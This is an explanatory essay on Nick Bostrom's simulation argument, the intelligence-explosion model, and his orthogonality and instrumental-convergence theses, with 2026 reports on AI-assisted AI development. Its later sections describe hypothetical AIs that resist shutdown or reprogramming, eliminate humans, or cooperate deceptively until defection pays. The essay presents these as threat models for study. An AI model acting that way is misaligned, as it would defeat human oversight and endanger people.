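In his 2003 paper, Bostrom wrote that if we began running ancestor simulations ourselves, this would be strong evidence against the first two propositions, and we would have to conclude that we live in a simulation. Thomas, in *Simulation Expectation*, rejects the common idea that discovering many simulations must raise the odds that we are in one. The 2025 FAQ gives this doubt some support. Bostrom suggests there that simulators might save computing power by preventing simulated civilisations from running their own simulations. If they usually did,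 our running some would be a sign that nobody was simulating us.

Bostrom has consistently played down the practical consequences. In the FAQ he recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to other people and animals, whether or not we live in a simulation. Schwitzgebel was less reassured, because many simulations might be brief or contain only one conscious person. Bostrom estimated that most simulated people would live in one-person simulations only if there were about 100 billion of these for every full ancestor simulation. But he broadly agreed with Schwitzgebel that the simulation hypothesis should make us take odd possibilities, including solipsism and imminent extinction, somewhat more seriously.

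### Would fear of being switched off stop everyone?

In a paper accepted by the journal *Analysis*, Harris argues for "no interest". The paper builds on the philosopher Preston Greene's argument that we should not create ancestor simulations. If we live in a simulation, the simulations we ran would use up our simulators' computing power, and they might shut us down to save it. Harris argues that other advanced civilisations have the same reason not to create ancestor simulations, and therefore don't.

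This motive is more likely than most to be shared by nearly all posthumans, because almost anyone would want to avoid being switched off, whereas a moral ban depends on their values. It would also apply to a civilisation in the original physical world, as long as that civilisation could not be sure it wasn't simulated.

Bostrom replies on his website that the agreement would have to be extraordinarily strong, because a few civilisations might care more about running simulations than about their own safety, and some of their members might go ahead anyway. The formula supports this if those few run enough simulations. Suppose that 1 civilisation in 100 reaches the posthuman stage, and that only one in a million of those takes the risk and runs a billion simulations. N is then 1,000, and with equal populations about 91% of people would still live in simulations.

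The motive may also weaken as more civilisations act on it. If almost no civilisations ran simulations, one that knew this would have little reason to fear being shut down. Harris's argument therefore works best if posthumans remain unsure how many others have refrained, or if they have further reasons not to run simulations.

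## Superintelligence, in the Big Think video and in his work before 2015

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could quickly develop uploaded minds and lifelike virtual worlds, so his views on AI and simulations are closely connected. Superintelligence is the main subject of the Big Think video. The video's transcript has some obvious mishearings, such as "AI stem cells", which must be "AIs themselves".

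### Intelligence as the source of technology

Bostrom begins the video by predicting that humans will probably build the first general intelligence smarter than themselves this century. He says that jet planes, art and political systems all came into the world through "the birth canal of the human brain", so artificial brains would "change the thing that is changing the world".

Bostrom (2009) had already used this image in *Superintelligence*, a short essay for the website Edge, where he wrote that all our inventions, philosophical ideas and scientific theories had passed through the birth canal of the human intellect. Both times, he argued that human brainpower limits how fast nearly everything else can improve, so increasing intelligence would matter more than any single invention.

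The essay also covers ways to make people cleverer, such as better infant nutrition, drugs, genetic selection and peer review. Bostrom thought we should pursue these vigorously, but he leaves them out of the video. According to Brundage's (2015) review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Bostrom had already settled on AI as the most plausible route to superintelligence by the time of his 2014 book.

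Bostrom's estimates of when human-level AI will arrive have become more definite. In 2009 he wrote that it did not seem imminent and might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries. In the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), he thought it "somewhat likely" to arrive this century. That September he told Oxford University Press about a survey of AI experts whose median view was a 50% chance by mid-century.

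### The space above human intelligence

Bostrom says in the video that there is a huge amount of space between our level of intelligence and God's. He had given some reasons in 2009, saying that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one and that a copy of an artificial mind starts with everything the original has learned. In the book he suggested that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

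The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, was less sure. He thought AI research might one day hit a wall because problems become exponentially more complex, which could also explain why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent despite their bigger brains. That would limit how clever a single machine could be, but it wouldn't stop a company from running a million fast copies of a machine as able as its best researchers. Bostrom's conclusion therefore doesn't depend entirely on minds being possible that are much cleverer than ours.

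### The feedback loop

Bostrom continues that once AI goes a little beyond the human level, the brains doing AI research will be AIs. He therefore sees a "significant chance" of an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced this idea in 1965, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts. In 2009 Bostrom described a type of scenario in which the whole process takes weeks or hours.

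The book has a simple model of how this could work. Let I be the system's intelligence, and O the effort that goes into improving it, which Bostrom calls optimisation power. R is the system's recalcitrance, or how hard it is to improve. Then

rate of change of I = O / R.

O includes the work of the AI, its developers and the rest of the world. At first, nearly all of it comes from humans. The "crossover" is the point where the AI contributes more than everyone else combined. After that, a more intelligent system puts more effort into its own improvement, so we can simplify by setting O equal to I.

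If recalcitrance is a constant k, the rate of change is I/k. Growth in proportion to size is exponential, so I = A × e^(t/k), where A is the starting level, and I doubles at regular intervals of about 0.69k. Exponential growth need not be an explosion, since a savings account that pays 1% interest also grows exponentially, as CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, points out on its blog. Whether it counts as an explosion depends on the doubling time, which Bostrom thought could be only seconds in some scenarios.

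If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that R = k/I, the rate of change is I²/k. A system that is twice as intelligent improves four times as fast, so it completes its next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third three, and intelligence would become infinite after two years. Bostrom doesn't believe this would literally happen, because the formula would fail as the system approached physical limits, if not sooner.

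His own example also includes a constant amount of human effort, which doubles the system's intelligence every 18 months before the crossover. After the crossover, the next three doublings take about 7.5, 4.7 and 2.7 months, and the system becomes a thousand times more intelligent in just under 18 months.

### What if improvement gets harder?

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objected that recalcitrance may rise with intelligence, because a system will make the easy improvements first. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra effort and growth is only linear. The outcome is very sensitive to this assumption, as the table shows for a system that supplies all the effort itself.

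| Recalcitrance as intelligence (I) rises | Rate of change of I | Growth of I over time (t) |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | Proportional to I² | Faster than exponential |
| Constant | Proportional to I | Exponential |
| Rises as the tenth root of I | Proportional to I^0.9 | Eventually like t^10 |
| Rises as the square root of I | Proportional to I^0.5 | Eventually like t² |
| Rises in proportion to I | Constant | Linear |

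Benthall supports the objection by looking at prediction, which is essential to most intelligent work. A system can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and its algorithms faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It has to interact with the world to get better data, and rewriting its own code is no substitute.

Bostrom's book briefly mentions rising recalcitrance and replies to the objection, although Benthall claims that Bostrom never mentions it. Bostrom thought a takeoff of months or years, or an even faster one, was a real possibility even if recalcitrance rose slightly around the human level, because the effort would rise too. He also expected some large one-off gains, such as from buying more hardware or letting a human-level AI read the whole internet. He concluded that a slow takeoff, lasting decades or more, was less likely but could not be ruled out.

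The first part of this reply is sound. Growth like t^10 isn't exponential, but it could still be alarmingly fast. Benthall's limits are real, but their existence doesn't show how far above human ability they lie. The argument from one-off gains is less convincing. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group on the book, asked why a human-level AI that reads very fast wouldn't have already read most of the internet on its way to that level. This turned out to be a good question, since developers have trained language models on vast amounts of web text from the start.

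The speed matters because it affects whether one project could take control. Bostrom looked at six twentieth-century technology races, in which the leader's advantage ranged from one month for human spaceflight to sixty months for missiles with multiple warheads. If a project with a six-month lead needed nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, it would finish three months before its rival reached the crossover.

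The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single project could get so far ahead. In his view, intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no one place to improve it.

### Evidence from 2026

AI now does much of the work of AI development, which provides some evidence on the feedback loop. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

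The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems that help researchers design, train and debug their successors. As Faisal (2026) noted in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

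These statements can both be true. AI could be doing much of the work needed to keep progress steady as improvements become harder to find. In Bostrom's model, if effort has grown a lot and the rate of improvement hasn't, recalcitrance must have risen. AI-written code may also add less useful effort than its volume suggests. I put more weight on the October report because it relies on measurements, while the coverage of the interview gives no figure for how much AI has contributed to the recent gains.

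Bostrom's prediction is about what happens after the crossover, so neither statement tests it directly. Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have reached that point yet. AI writes over 75% of its production code, The News International reported, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions. Even so, the evidence counts against the idea that automating most coding is enough to accelerate progress.

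Another obstacle is the time each pass round the loop takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the generation time. Growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. In Bostrom's 18-month example, the tenth doubling takes less than a day. If designing, training and testing a better system still took weeks, real progress would have fallen behind his curve by then, though it could still be very fast.

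### Why a superintelligence might not share our values

Bostrom then says in the video that a superintelligence could give us vastly better tools for dealing with disease, pollution and poverty. He thinks all the plausible paths to a really great future involve building one at some point. This goes further than the 2009 essay, in which he called the potential upside enormous but left open whether the consequences would be good or bad.

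The first danger he names is a superintelligence that overrides human civilisation with its own values. He doesn't explain why its values would differ from ours, but he had done so earlier in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). That paper uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill can serve any goal. A program that searches for winning chess moves would be just as good at finding losing ones if someone reversed its scoring.

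This led him to the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could have no goal except calculating the digits of pi. There are minor exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that intelligence does not guarantee that a being will discover what is morally right and do it. Even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, he says, a brilliant planner might lack the ability to understand them. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at getting what he wants.

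The thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom told Oxford University Press that most possible final goals would be disastrous. Developers don't choose goals at random, so he also needs the premise that good goals are harder to build in than bad ones. In the 2012 paper he wrote that an AI that values only the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. This premise is most convincing if programmers have to specify the goal exactly. It is less clear for systems that learn from human writing and feedback, although it is hard to check what goals such systems have learned.

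### Why many goals lead to the same behaviour

Bostrom's other thesis in the paper, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. An AI with a goal that extends into the future is more likely to achieve it if the AI still exists and still has that goal. It therefore has a reason to avoid being shut down or reprogrammed, even if it places no value on its own survival. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would also help with almost any goal.

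He illustrated this for Oxford University Press with an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. It might eliminate humans to prevent them from switching it off, and might also use the atoms in their bodies to make more paperclips. Asked whether we could just switch off a superintelligence, he replied that it would anticipate this. He added that other great apes would not have a much better chance against us if every human had an off-switch on the back of the neck.

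An AI with a modest goal may still be dangerous. An AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to recheck its count. This follows only if the extra checking doesn't conflict with anything else in the AI's goal. A penalty for using resources, for example, would give it a reason to stop. Bostrom also accepts that the argument becomes more complicated when an AI faces rivals of similar power.

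If Bostrom is right, an AI's good behaviour is weak evidence that its goals are good. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with humans for as long as cooperation produced the most digits. He wrote that if its situation changed so that destroying humanity would produce more, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn".

### Destructive use and digital minds

Bostrom's next category in the video is destructive uses of the technology, which he mentions in one sentence. He had raised the idea before. In 2009 he listed "weapons of all kinds" among the things a superintelligence could develop, and in the book he asked how many people's desires would control the design of the first successful project.

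He spends more time on the third kind of failure, in which we build digital minds that may be conscious or have moral status and then treat them badly. He points out that most people think even a lab mouse has some moral status. If so, a mind doesn't need to be as intelligent as a human to matter morally, and we might have obligations to AIs well before they become superintelligent.

Neither the 2009 essay nor the 2014 interview mentions the welfare of AIs, but Bostrom was already writing about it by 2014. His book of that year has a section on "mind crime", the possibility that a superintelligence would create conscious minds inside its own computations and harm them. Another section, on an economy of digital workers, is titled "Voluntary slavery, casual death". In the same year, he and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published a chapter that discusses the moral status of machines.

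By the time of the video, Bostrom was giving the subject much more prominence. In the book, mind crime is one of several ways a superintelligence could go wrong, whereas in the video the treatment of AIs is one of three main ways the whole transition could fail. In a paper whose current version dates from 2023, he and Carl Shulman make specific proposals about AIs with moral status and political rights. He says on his website that working out the terms of coexistence is increasingly urgent.

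Someone who thinks that only living tissue can be conscious will be less worried, just as they would reject the simulation argument. But if digital minds can suffer, the scale could be enormous because software is easy to copy. This concern may also conflict with the first, since restricting an AI or switching it off could protect people but wrong the AI.

### The abstract argument and everyday experience

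Bostrom ends the video by admitting that he finds his own conclusions hard to believe. When he considers the question abstractly, it seems to him that AI could soon exceed human intelligence and change everything. Yet it also seems incredible to him that the familiar world could change so radically in our lifetime, perhaps turning us into uploaded creatures with "Jupiter sized minds". He recommends keeping both ways of thinking and struggling with the tension between them.

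In the book he had been more willing to explain this disbelief away. He cited Hanson's estimates that the world economy took 224,000 years to double among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double about every two weeks. Bostrom wrote that this seems fantastic, but that people in earlier periods might have found today's growth equally preposterous. He did not put much weight on the extrapolation.

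Everyday experience is poor evidence against an intelligence explosion, because life would probably feel fairly normal until shortly before one. But some disbelief in a long argument is reasonable. If a conclusion depends on five independent steps and each is 80% likely, the chance that all five are right is about 33%. Bostrom similarly conceded in the book's preface that many of its points were probably wrong.

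Bostrom has since become more confident that superintelligence is near. On his website in 2026, he describes its arrival as "presumably not very far off". He adds that we "mostly spent the time on the couch munching potato chips" when we could have used the years since the book to prepare.
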